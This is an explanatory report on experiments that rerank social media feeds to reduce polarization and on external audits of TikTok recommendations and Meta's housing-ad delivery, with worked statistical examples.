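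| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

People who were switched to an algorithmic feed moved toward conservative positions on questions such as the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents. People who were switched off an algorithmic feed didn't move back.

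The accounts people follow may explain the difference. X's algorithm showed 27% more posts by political activists than the time-ordered feed did, and 58% fewer by news organisations. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. By the end of the experiment, even their time-ordered feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

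This explanation is plausible but uncertain. Only 1,206 people started on the time-ordered feed, and they had chosen it, so they may react to an algorithm differently from people who accept the default. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits made little difference, but the team couldn't adjust for others, such as a desire for control.

If the explanation is right, a chronological feed is a weak remedy for people who have already spent years on an engagement feed. It is also a flawed baseline. Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter compared the engagement feed with recent tweets from accounts that users followed, but the algorithm had probably influenced whom they followed, so the audit may have understated the algorithm's effect.

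### Changing a feed inside the browser

A browser extension lets researchers try feeds that no platform offers. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used one on X. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook and Reddit. It works as follows:

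1. A participant opens the site, and the platform sends a batch of posts to the browser.
2. The extension intercepts the batch before it appears and forwards it to the researchers' server.
3. The server scores the posts, usually with a language model, and sends back a new order. It can also remove posts or add ones that the researchers have collected elsewhere.
4. The browser shows the result.

In Stray's experiment, the control group's posts went through the same process but came back in their original order, so both groups waited equally long. The team gradually lengthened the delay over each person's first two weeks, because a sudden slowdown might have made people uninstall the extension.

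The method works only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones. The server can reorder only the posts in the current batch, about 50 on X. Stray's team left ads and pictures without captions in place because its models needed text.

### How bridging-based ranking scores a post

Bridging-based ranking favours posts valued by people who usually disagree with each other. The Ash Center at Harvard wants it to be the default on social media instead of engagement ranking, which the center considers divisive, or chronological order, which rewards whoever posts most.

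One way to score a post is to estimate how many people in each group approve of it and use the lower figure. In this invented example, group 1 makes up 60% of users and group 2 the other 40%.

| Post | Approval in group 1 | Approval in group 2 | Average over all users | Less favourable group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: insult aimed at group 2 | 90% | 10% | 58% | 10% |
| B: true report of corruption in group 2's party | 80% | 20% | 56% | 20% |
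| C: proposal for a compromise on housing | 55% | 50% | 53% | 50% |
| D: insult aimed at group 1 | 5% | 95% | 41% | 5% |

Ranking by the average puts the insult from the larger group first and the compromise third. Ranking by the less favourable group puts the compromise first, because enthusiasm in one group can't make up for dislike in the other. But Group 2 dislikes the report of corruption nearly as much as the insult, so this rule puts both far below the compromise, even though the report is true and matters to everyone.

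X already uses approval across groups to help decide which user-written corrections to show on posts, and Meta has used it as a signal for ranking comments. Researchers also use "bridging" for a different method, which scores a post's language for qualities such as compassion or curiosity instead of estimating approval. A post can score well on one and badly on the other, as when a politely worded argument for a tax rise appeals to only one party.

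### Moving hostile posts up or down

In July and August 2024, Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 American users of X who were Democrats or Republicans and had at least some politics in their feeds. They later published the study in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four counted as hostile. About 11% of the posts people saw at the start met this definition.

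The team left the feed as it was for three days, then changed it for seven. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts so far down that people saw them only if they scrolled a long way. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics. Each experiment had its own control group. The table shows feelings on scales from 0 to 100, with 95% ranges for warmth.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
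|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, the day after | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Opposite changes had opposite effects, and the effects didn't differ significantly by party, which is reassuring. Few people can have guessed the purpose, since 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. But both ranges for warmth nearly reach zero, and moving down about 85 hostile posts a day had roughly as large an effect as adding 11. Perhaps the added posts were unusually effective, or the estimates are imprecise.

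The effects on anger and sadness had faded by the final survey. That survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show whether the extra warmth lasted.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, and concluded that any effect on engagement would be small. That conclusion is a little optimistic. When hostile posts were moved down, people reposted 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group. The difference could easily be chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real fall of that size, which would worry a platform.

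### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues ran a much larger test from September 2024 to February 2025. They held a contest for new ranking algorithms, which a panel of academics judged, and picked three of the entries. They then added two simpler rankers of their own:

- **Uprank Bridging** moves posts and comments up if their language scores well for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
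- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** does the same but subtracts points for insults, threats, stereotyping, moral outrage and similar features.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaces the most political fifth of a feed, mainly with posts that clash with common ideas about the parties, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
- **Diverse Approval** replaces posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expects both average Democrats and average Republicans to find valuable. It uses the lower of the two predicted ratings, as in the example above.
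- **Add News** inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics, matched to topics the user already sees, up to 15% of the feed.

The sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. Each person got one of the five rankers or, in the control group, the platform's own order. The next table shows the effects on polarization and reported experience in standard deviations, and on use in minutes per day. An asterisk again means p < 0.05.

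| Ranker | Polarization | Reported experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
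| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

The polarization index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about having friends in each party. The thermometer gap alone, which averaged about 40 points, shrank by 1.5 points, a drop significant only at the 10% level.

#### How solid the result on polarization is

Three of the ten main outcomes the team had named in advance changed: polarization, time on the platforms, and reported experience, which got worse. Support for political violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, empathy, political knowledge and well-being didn't change significantly. The 95% range for well-being is about −0.04 to +0.03 SD, so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely.

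Testing ten outcomes raises the risk of a false positive, so the strict Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The paper's figures imply a p-value of about 0.02 for the reduction in polarization, which would miss that threshold, and about 0.002 for the worse experience, which would meet it. By this standard, the evidence that the new feeds were less pleasant is stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarization.

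A small real effect is still the most likely explanation. The team designed four of the five rankers specifically to reduce polarization, so polarization wasn't just one of ten outcomes, and all five estimates point in the same direction. However, the rankers share one control group, so a chance imbalance in that group would push every estimate the same way.

Stray and colleagues' 1.5 points and Piccardi's 2.1 measure different things, though Stray and colleagues also find the similarity reassuring. Piccardi's figure is a change in warmth toward the other party, while the 1.5 is a change in the gap in warmth between the two parties. Part of that change came from people cooling toward their own party, so warmth toward the other party probably rose by well under 1.5 points. Neither part is statistically significant on its own.

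#### Differences between the rankers

The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranker looks like the best compromise, since it reduced polarization without a significant loss in reported experience. Add News reduced polarization about as much but made people's experience worse and didn't improve their knowledge of the news. The experiment was too small to establish that any ranker reduced polarization more than another, so this order could change in a repeat.

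Diverse Approval is the only one of the five rankers that orders posts by the approval of whichever group likes them less, and it had the smallest estimated effect on polarization. That counts somewhat against the approach, but the test was not a strong one. The ranker relied on a language model's predictions of what each party would like, which the team never systematically checked against real people's opinions. It also started a month later than the two rankers that score language. The Challenge therefore provides better evidence for moving insults and outrage down the feed than for ranking by approval across groups.

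Add News and Challenging Stereotypes may have worsened people's experience because the news is often unpleasant and people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted. Both rankers also added posts from accounts people didn't follow. Stray and colleagues measured experience with questions from the Neely index, including whether people had a meaningful connection with someone. Posts from strangers may not help with that. The rankers never went through user testing, so a product team might be able to make them more pleasant.

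#### Time on the platforms

People in the sample used these sites on their computers for only a few minutes a day, so a small change in minutes can be a sizeable share of their use. With all five rankers combined, time spent fell by about 7% of average use on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by about 11% on X. The paper's title describes reducing polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement", which is fair for X but somewhat overstates the results for Facebook and Reddit.

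The totals in the paper's tables also need some care because they are almost identical to the results for the two language-scoring rankers alone. On X, the total is +0.32 minutes, while a plain average of the five results would be +0.13. The statistical model probably explains this. It compares people on the same date and at the same number of days since their start, and most of the control group's start dates match only the two rankers that began first. If so, the other three contribute very little to the total, and the separate results are a better guide.

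Nobody knows why use rose on X. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, guesses that X had promoted infuriating content so heavily that users found a calmer feed a relief. The results for most of the rankers fit this explanation, but one, Diverse Approval, cut use of X by about half a minute a day, or 17%.

#### Dropout and cost

Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, and 53% of the sample answered at least one of the two follow-ups. That share was about the same for every ranker, so dropout probably didn't cause the results, but it made them less precise. Among people who hadn't used X in the two weeks before the experiment, the effect on polarization was −0.015 SD and not significant. The benefit may therefore depend on X, although the estimate for this smaller group is less certain.

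Recruitment cost over $400,000, most of which went to finding participants rather than paying them for surveys. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, and the team thinks it nearly exhausted the US supply of research participants for a few weeks. Each ranker was assigned about a seventh of the sample, so its share of the recruitment cost was roughly $57,000, or $80,000 if the five rankers also split the cost of the control group. Engineers and software cost extra. These costs are high for academics but very low for a large platform, which already has users and could change their feeds directly.

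### Building a feed from scratch

On Bluesky, researchers can control the whole feed algorithm instead of reordering posts that another company's algorithm has selected. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady et al., 2026) used this control to compare three feeds over eight weeks around the 2024 election. The study randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to an engagement-ranked feed, a time-ordered feed, or a "diversified extremity" feed that limits very frequent posters, moves toxic posts down and favours constructive ones.

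*Detox for Social Media*, from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, reports that the engagement feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage than the time-ordered feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. After the election, users of the engagement feed also thought that partisans disliked each other more, by about 4.5 points for the other party and 3.5 for their own. They were less accurate about how acceptable other people found toxic political posts, though not in the direction the researchers had predicted.

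The engagement feed evidently changed what people believed about their fellow citizens, but Northwestern University (2026) reports that it had no significant effect on what they posted, liked or shared. This may be because few people engage with toxic posts. Only 13.6% of participants ever did, and the most active 5% accounted for three quarters of that engagement.

The redesigned feed improved people's sense of what others find acceptable but didn't significantly reduce animosity. The animosity result is weak evidence against the redesign, because Brady and colleagues designed the study to detect effects of 0.20 SD, about seven times the Challenge's effect on polarization. In the paper's peer review file, a referee warned before the study began that similar experiments had found much smaller effects with far larger samples. Enjoyment of Bluesky fell after the election with the engagement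 feed but not with the redesigned one. However, the team built the engagement feed itself, and a commercial platform might have built a more enjoyable one.

Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, tested bridging by approval more directly. In a two-wave experiment, they used participants' reactions to rank posts, then measured how people's beliefs changed. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* lists the rankings they compared, including rankings by total engagement, by approval within a person's own political group, and by approval from both liberals and conservatives, as well as an "intelligence-based" ranking that favours posts expected to make a group's beliefs more accurate.

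The results partly supported the ideas that bridging brings people's beliefs closer together and that intelligence-based ranking makes beliefs more accurate. Ranking by approval within a person's own group produced the most polarized and least accurate beliefs. "Polarized" here means that people's beliefs moved apart, not that they disliked the other side.

Participants often found the high-engagement posts that misled them interesting, high-quality and insightful, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026). This is a problem for the item-level surveys described earlier, because these users would have rated the posts favourably. Burton's experiment did not take place on a working social network, so it is better evidence that a ranking can have these effects than of how large they are on a real platform.

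### Whether such small effects matter

A change of 0.027 SD is too small for any one person to notice, but a platform can apply it to everyone. Suppose polarization follows a normal distribution and the top 5% of users count as extremely polarized. If everyone moves down by 0.027 SD, the share above the old cut-off falls to about 4.7%, which is roughly 270,000 fewer people on a platform with 100 million users. The assumption that everyone moves equally may well be wrong, though, since the most hostile users could be the hardest to shift.

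The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives three reasons to expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones. As the previous section explained, a test on scattered individuals also misses the benefits to other users and the new incentives for creators.

The limit on phones matters a lot because the extension covered only about 8.5 minutes of use a day on average, while half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. The effect on creators could be good or bad, since some would probably learn to phrase an attack as a compassionate personal story.

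The Challenge also lasted longer than most efforts to reduce polarization. One-off exercises, such as a conversation or a quiz, have reduced polarization by 5.4 points on average, but the effect wears off. A new ranking can keep reducing it for as long as the platform uses that ranking. Stray and colleagues think six months was long enough to capture the lasting effect, because users usually adjust to a new ranking within about three months.

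They also compare the 1.5 points with the long-run rise in American polarization, about 0.6 points a year, so the effect equals two and a half years of increase. This doesn't mean that feeds caused the rise. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) say it is a misperception that social media is a primary cause of polarization or that most people see a lot of problematic content. Budak also worked on the Challenge, and the two positions are compatible, because a better feed can reduce polarization a little even though most of it has other causes.

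More fundamentally, affective polarization may be the wrong thing to measure. People worry about it because it might lead to violence or weaken democracy, so it is itself a proxy metric. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence for this link. In their experiment, polarization fell slightly, but support for political violence didn't. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, improved by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, which suggests some benefit beyond the change in thermometer scores.

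It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond American politics. All the field experiments took place in the United States, and all but Gauthier's ran at least partly during a presidential election campaign. The Challenge's sample was 62% Democratic and consisted of people who use social media on a computer. Bridging is also unusually simple with two large parties. In a country with six parties, a rule that scores each post by the least favourable group's response would let supporters of one small party push down posts that everyone else values, so an operator would have to decide which groups count.

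Piccardi's experiment left out people who saw almost no politics, and hostile posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds. People who see little political content have less to gain from reordering. None of these experiments tested whether a new ranking reduces other harms, such as harassment, compulsive use or contact between strangers and children.

### Whether a feed should try to depolarize people

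Even a large effect wouldn't settle whether platforms should reorder feeds to reduce hostility. Many people think hostility toward the other party is justified, and some political movements have relied on anger about real injustices. A ranker that penalizes moral outrage will sometimes hide a justified complaint. Piccardi's eight features include opposition to bipartisanship, which is an ordinary political position, although the extension moved a post only if it had at least three other features too.

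Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it or enforce agreement. That is a reasonable aim, but someone has to define "constructive". In the Challenge, researchers chose the classifiers, the thresholds and the news outlets. Challenging Stereotypes excluded strongly partisan posts on either side, so it treated political moderation as a mark of quality.

Brady is more neutral in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*: "We're not making any claims about what is good or bad." On this view, the redesigned feed only makes posts more representative by reducing the influence of extreme users. One referee had already questioned whether "representative" described the original plan, which also reserved at least a quarter of the feed for posts from the other party. The referee suggested calling the feed depolarizing, and noted that a truly representative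 selection could be the most polarizing of the three.

An engagement feed isn't neutral either. In 2023, X's algorithm changed some people's political views without anyone asking whether they wanted that. An operator has to choose some order, but can at least disclose what it favours and check whether it treats one party's posts worse than the other's.

Getting users' consent would answer part of the objection. Participants in these experiments agreed to let researchers change their feeds, while a platform that changed its default would affect everyone. Several members of the Challenge team are building GreenEarth, an open-source project that will let Bluesky users choose feeds of this kind. But few people change their feed settings, and those who choose a calmer feed may not be the ones who most need it.

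## Auditing a ranking system from outside

An external audit measures what a ranking system does without changing it, so users, customers and regulators don't have to rely on the operator's own tests. The researchers in the previous section, by contrast, changed what volunteers saw in their feeds. The audits of Twitter and of the health-care score each began with a suspected harm. An auditor who doesn't already suspect a particular harm first has to choose what to test.

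### Choosing which harms to test

The auditing company ORCAA makes this choice with a table called the ethical matrix. Its founder, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2023), outlines the table in *Dealing with High Impact AI*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* describes the procedure more fully, and ORCAA's slides in the California State Assembly's *Algorithm Audits* (2025) add the last step.

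1. Describe one use of the system: who uses it, on whom, and to decide what.
2. List everyone it affects, including the operator. A subgroup with its own concerns gets its own row.
3. Ask people from each group how the system could fail them and how it could benefit them. Their answers become the columns.
4. Colour each cell according to how likely the harm is, how many people would suffer it and how badly. Red means grave harm or a broken law, yellow means some worry, and green means none.
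5. Write a statistical test and a remedy for each of the main risks.

Here is an invented matrix for a short-video feed.

| Group | Self-harm videos in the feed | Late-night use | Low reach for harmless posts about mental illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers with depression | Red | Red | Yellow |
| Other viewers | Yellow | Yellow | Green |
| People who post about their recovery | Yellow | Green | Red |
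| The platform | Yellow | Green | Green |

An auditor who consulted only the platform would have no red cells to test. ORCAA recommends starting each item on the list with "It would be a problem if". The first red cell could become "It would be a problem if 13-year-olds who watch videos about depression got self-harm videos more than twice as often as other 13-year-olds." This wording specifies the two groups to compare and a limit on the difference between them.

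When a system ranks people, the auditor also has to decide which differences between groups are legitimate. Colorado's draft rules for life insurers call for comparing approvals and prices across races, but let insurers account for age, gender, tobacco use and the type and size of the policy. Credit scores are harder to justify as a control in audits of mortgage lending. They have long counted mortgage payments but only recently began to count rent. This favours homeowners, so adjusting for credit scores could hide some of the discrimination the audit is meant to detect.

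The evidence for the matrix is thin. The MIT Sloan article argues that the matrix could have prevented the failure of Tessa, a chatbot on an eating-disorder charity's website that gave dieting advice. But the article's matrix was drawn up after the failure, when it was already clear which cell mattered. A fairer test would give the method to auditors who don't know what went wrong.

### Test accounts

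The auditor can then choose among four sources of evidence.

| Source | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Whether one feature of an account, such as its stated age, changes its recommendations | How many real users get the same recommendations |
| Data donated by users | What some real people saw or watched | What caused it |
| Public data interface | What is on the platform and how popular it is | Who received it, and why |
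| Access inside the company | In principle, what every user received and how a change affected them | Anything the operator leaves out of the audit |

Most outside audits of feeds use sock puppets, which are fake accounts that a program controls. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier audits with this method.

1. Create two new accounts with the same settings and run them at the same time, so that any change to the platform affects both.
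2. Give one account a single difference, such as another country or a habit of liking videos on certain topics.
3. Let each account go through 250 recommended videos, then repeat this three times at intervals of about a day so that the recommender can react.
4. Record each video's description, hashtags, creator and view count.
5. Compare the two lists. Identical accounts also get partly different videos, so run a pair with no difference between them to measure this noise.

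Some auditors take further precautions. For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers trained accounts on partisan channels and, before measuring anything else, checked the recommended videos to confirm that TikTok had inferred each account's politics. The YouTube audit in *Empire Amplifier* (2026) ran on computers inside Kyrgyzstan and used each account only once, so that one test could not influence the next.

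Auditors can identify a cause by comparing two accounts that differ in only one respect, provided the accounts work as intended. Mosnar and colleagues requested their bots' data from TikTok under EU privacy law and found that the recommender may not have used the bots' likes and follows in some of their tests. Following an account on TikTok's website didn't seem to work even for accounts that weren't bots. A finding that likes have little effect could therefore mean that TikTok gives them little weight, or that it distrusted those accounts.

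The website may also differ from the phone app that most people use. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) presents a way to audit the app itself, including its "Not Interested" button. The paper cautions that the button may have a measurable effect and still do less than users expect.

### How much 100 recommendations can show

Suppose test accounts with an interest in dieting get 12 harmful videos in 100 recommendations, and baseline accounts get 4 in 100. That is three times as many, a difference of 8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval for the difference is

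0.08 ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 100) = 0.08 ± 0.074

or about 0.6 to 15.4 points. The ratio is equally uncertain, with an interval from about 1 to 9, so a headline of "three times as many" would sound far more exact than the data allow.

This calculation assumes that recommendations are independent, but those to the same account aren't, because the system chooses each one partly based on how the account responded to the last. An account that lingers on one harmful video may get several more. Suppose each set of 100 recommendations went to five accounts, 20 to each.

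| Harmful videos out of 20 | Account 1 | Account 2 | Account 3 | Account 4 | Account 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in dieting | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The totals are still 12 and 4, but one account got two thirds of the harmful videos. If the auditor treats each account as one observation, the interval runs from about −12 to +28 points, so the result is no longer significant.

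Adding accounts gives an audit much more information than running longer sessions. If the outcomes of recommendations to the same account have a correlation of 0.05, then 100 recommendations split evenly among five accounts contain as much information as 100 / (1 + 19 × 0.05) ≈ 51 independent ones. Letting the same five accounts scroll ten times as far raises this only to 91, while using fifty accounts with 20 recommendations each raises it to 513.

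### Donated data, public interfaces and inside access

Test accounts can't measure the late-night use in the matrix, because the auditor sets when they scroll, so the auditor needs data from real people. Volunteers can download their own history, which EU law entitles them to request, and pass it on. The auditor then removes private details, labels the videos and looks for patterns. Mosnar and colleagues describe a study by Zannettou and colleagues that used TikTok histories this way and found that people don't finish most of the videos they start. Browser extensions like Mozilla's collect similar data as people browse.

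Donated data record natural behaviour, but they can't show what caused it. If a teenager's history is full of self-harm videos, the recommender may have suggested them or the teenager may have searched for them. The most ashamed or distressed users are also probably the least likely to share their history.

A platform's public data interface, or API, lets researchers request posts in bulk. The auditor picks search terms, downloads the matching posts with their view counts and classifies them. This is a good way to find out whether a platform hosts a lot of pro-anorexia videos, but as Mosnar and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how the algorithm behaves.

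An auditor with access inside the company could in principle answer almost any question. For example, they could use the logs to count how many 13-year-olds received a given video, then compare them with a holdout group. Commissioned audits can be much narrower. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an external audit. The auditors reviewed the company's procedures and examined selected projects in depth, but did not test any individual AI system. Such an audit can find that a team skipped a required check, but not that a model treats some patients worse than others. The main difficulties were organisational, such as agreeing on standards across independent divisions and deciding what the audit should cover.

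### Recent audits of TikTok

For *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), Saffari and Pierri created accounts in France, Italy and Sweden with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40, three for each combination of country and age. Around New Year 2026, the accounts only scrolled. In April, they scrolled, searched for terms linked to harmful content, and scrolled again. Saffari and Pierri sampled about 6,000 of the 36,971 videos collected and used a language model to sort them into 13 categories of harm based on TikTok's own guidelines. The table gives the share of harmful videos when accounts only scrolled.

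| Country | Age 13 | Age 19 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 24.5% | 22.5% |
| Italy | 27.9% | 48.6% |
| Sweden | 23.7% | 38.4% |

In France the rate was about 23% at every age, so a stated age of 13 gave an account no visible protection. Harmful videos made up 35–56% of search results, but their share of the feed went back to its earlier level afterwards, which suggests that a single round of searching doesn't have a lasting effect on how much harmful content the feed shows.

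The 26-point gap between Italian and French 19-year-olds is probably real. With roughly 150 to 220 labelled videos in each group, the margin of error would be about 10 points if the videos were independent, and the gap would still exceed the margin if clustering doubled it. The four-point spread among 13-year-olds could easily be due to chance.

The exact rates are less reliable. The language model's agreement with native speakers was only 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one comparison, correcting for the model's known errors raised the rate for French 40-year-olds from at most 32% to about 49% and put France ahead of Italy. "Harmful" is also a broad label, and sexually suggestive videos were the largest category in every group. TikTok could fairly object that the accounts scrolled every 0.5 to 1 seconds, faster than anyone watching the videos would. The results are therefore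 better evidence of what TikTok shows a new account by default than of what an engaged teenager sees.

In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments to audit political content. Test accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did, according to PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the other side. Yasir Zaki, one of the researchers, says that differences in how people engage with the videos can't explain the skew. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, given the number of experiments, but test accounts can't show whether anyone at TikTok intended the skew.

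Campaign groups tend to publish more striking numbers from fewer accounts. Faisal's (2026) *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos* reports that CCDH, now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, created six accounts posing as 13-year-old boys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. The accounts paused on and liked videos about appearance and muscle building during two hours of scrolling. CCDH's *Protect Kids from Online Harm* reports that one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's rules by the second hour, and that self-harm recommendations rose 19-fold after researchers simulated worsening body anxiety.

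The 6,781 posts in this test came from only six accounts, so the 19-fold increase could depend heavily on one or two of them. A large ratio can also come from a tiny starting rate. CCDH uses the results to campaign for legislation, which gives it a motive to lead with its most alarming figure. Still, if even one of the six accounts gets self-harm videos within minutes, that is a failure worth fixing.

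### Whether audits lead to repair

CCDH had already tested TikTok in 2022. Its report *Deadly by Design* found that accounts with "loseweight" in their usernames got 12 times as many self-harm and suicide recommendations as standard accounts. Amnesty International first reported a similar problem in 2023. Almost 18 months later, its *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young People's Mental Health* (2025) concluded that the company had still not dealt with the risks. In October 2025, Amnesty's *TikTok still steering vulnerable children and young people* reported that TikTok showed teenage test accounts in France videos romanticising suicide within three to four hours.

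These results are good evidence that the problem persists, but they don't show whether it has become smaller. CCDH's figures of 12 and 19 come from tests with different designs, so the increase doesn't mean that TikTok got worse. To measure whether a company's changes reduced the problem, an auditor has to run the same test before and after them.

New safety features need testing as well, because a company can announce one in response to criticism without making it work. Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features* that a June 2026 study tested 86 child-safety features on these four platforms and found more than half broken, buried or missing. Duffy (2026) notes in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* that companies have for years offered such tools as proof that they prioritise young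 users' well-being.

Audits have sometimes led companies to change their systems. The manufacturer of the health-care score worked with its auditors and changed the prediction target. Meta changed how it distributes housing ads, but only after a lawsuit.

### Meta's housing ads

Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram choose a target audience, and Meta's software decides who in that audience sees the ad. Journalists and researchers had found that its choices could skew by race and gender even when the advertiser's targeting was neutral. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System for housing ads. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined both the settlement and the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*.

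The system works with impressions, meaning the number of times an ad appears on someone's screen. It compares each group's share of an ad's impressions with that group's share of all ad impressions in the eligible audience over the previous 30 days:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − actual share|

If men's eligible share is 50% and their actual share is 40%, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 10%. A tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men for the shares to match. When the shares diverge, the system changes the bids Meta makes on the advertiser's behalf. The settlement sets targets for ads with at least 1,000 impressions.

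| Limit on variance | Ads that must meet it for gender | Ads that must meet it for estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.7% | 81.0% |
| 5% | 84.5% | 61.0% |

The consultancy Guidehouse checks Meta's compliance. Meta proposed the firm, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and pays it. Every four months, Guidehouse receives summary figures from Meta, recalculates the variance and compares it with the targets. It can't access Meta's internal data, and it doesn't run test ads or receive information on costs.

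Imana and colleagues bought each of their test ads twice, once with a housing label, which switches the system on, and once without. The ads were for other things, such as a hair product, golf and universities, because Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads. Six ads, two attributes (race and gender) and three audiences made 36 pairs. The system reduced variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs that measured it, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by gender was already below 5% without the system in most pairs.

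The team had no access to the true eligible shares, so it estimated them by averaging across the ads that ran with the system on. This may make those ads look closer to the target than they were. But the system clearly made very different ads reach a similar mix of people, which is most of what the settlement required.

The system met its target, but with it on, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost the advertiser 12% more per person reached. In four of six comparisons with the hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad less. This is called levelling down, because the gap closes without anyone becoming better off.

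The target can also be gamed. It counts impressions, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times would have no gender variance. It also counts every ad equally, however many impressions it gets, so Meta could exempt the largest ones. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of all impressions. Imana and colleagues say the settlement allows both tactics but do not report catching Meta using either.

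The researchers' alternative to Meta's system was to divide an ad's budget equally among four groups defined by race and gender and run a separate campaign for each. For the same money, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, so the loss of reach came from Meta's design and fairness didn't require it. No one has measured how either approach affects who finds a home, which is the outcome that matters most.

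Meta also applies the system voluntarily to job and credit ads. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as housing, 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users. The share was 55–60% with a job or credit label and 60–65% with no label. The test covered only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the system changed ad delivery much more where Meta was legally required to meet a numerical target.

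### Obstacles for auditors

Platforms can withdraw the data that auditors rely on. Many early audits studied YouTube because its public interface let researchers trace recommendations, but *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) explains that this is no longer possible. Researchers can still collect recommendations with test accounts, but this takes more work, and platforms' terms usually forbid fake accounts.

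Auditors also face legal risks. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, but a small organisation has to pay for its defence even when it wins.

A single audit is a poor guide to how a feed works a few years later, because the systems keep changing. An earlier audit of TikTok found that following an account influenced the feed most. When Mosnar and colleagues ran their version more than three and a half years later, the time spent watching a video mattered most. TikTok may have changed its algorithm, or the problem with the bots' follows may explain the difference. Results also depended on the topics the bots watched and on the metric the team used to compare feeds.

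Repeating an audit takes a lot of labour. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months on theirs, partly because changes to TikTok's website had broken the old code. Labelling used to be another large expense, but Saffari and Pierri paid only about $50 for the language model. Two native speakers per country still each worked unpaid for about five days to check its labels.

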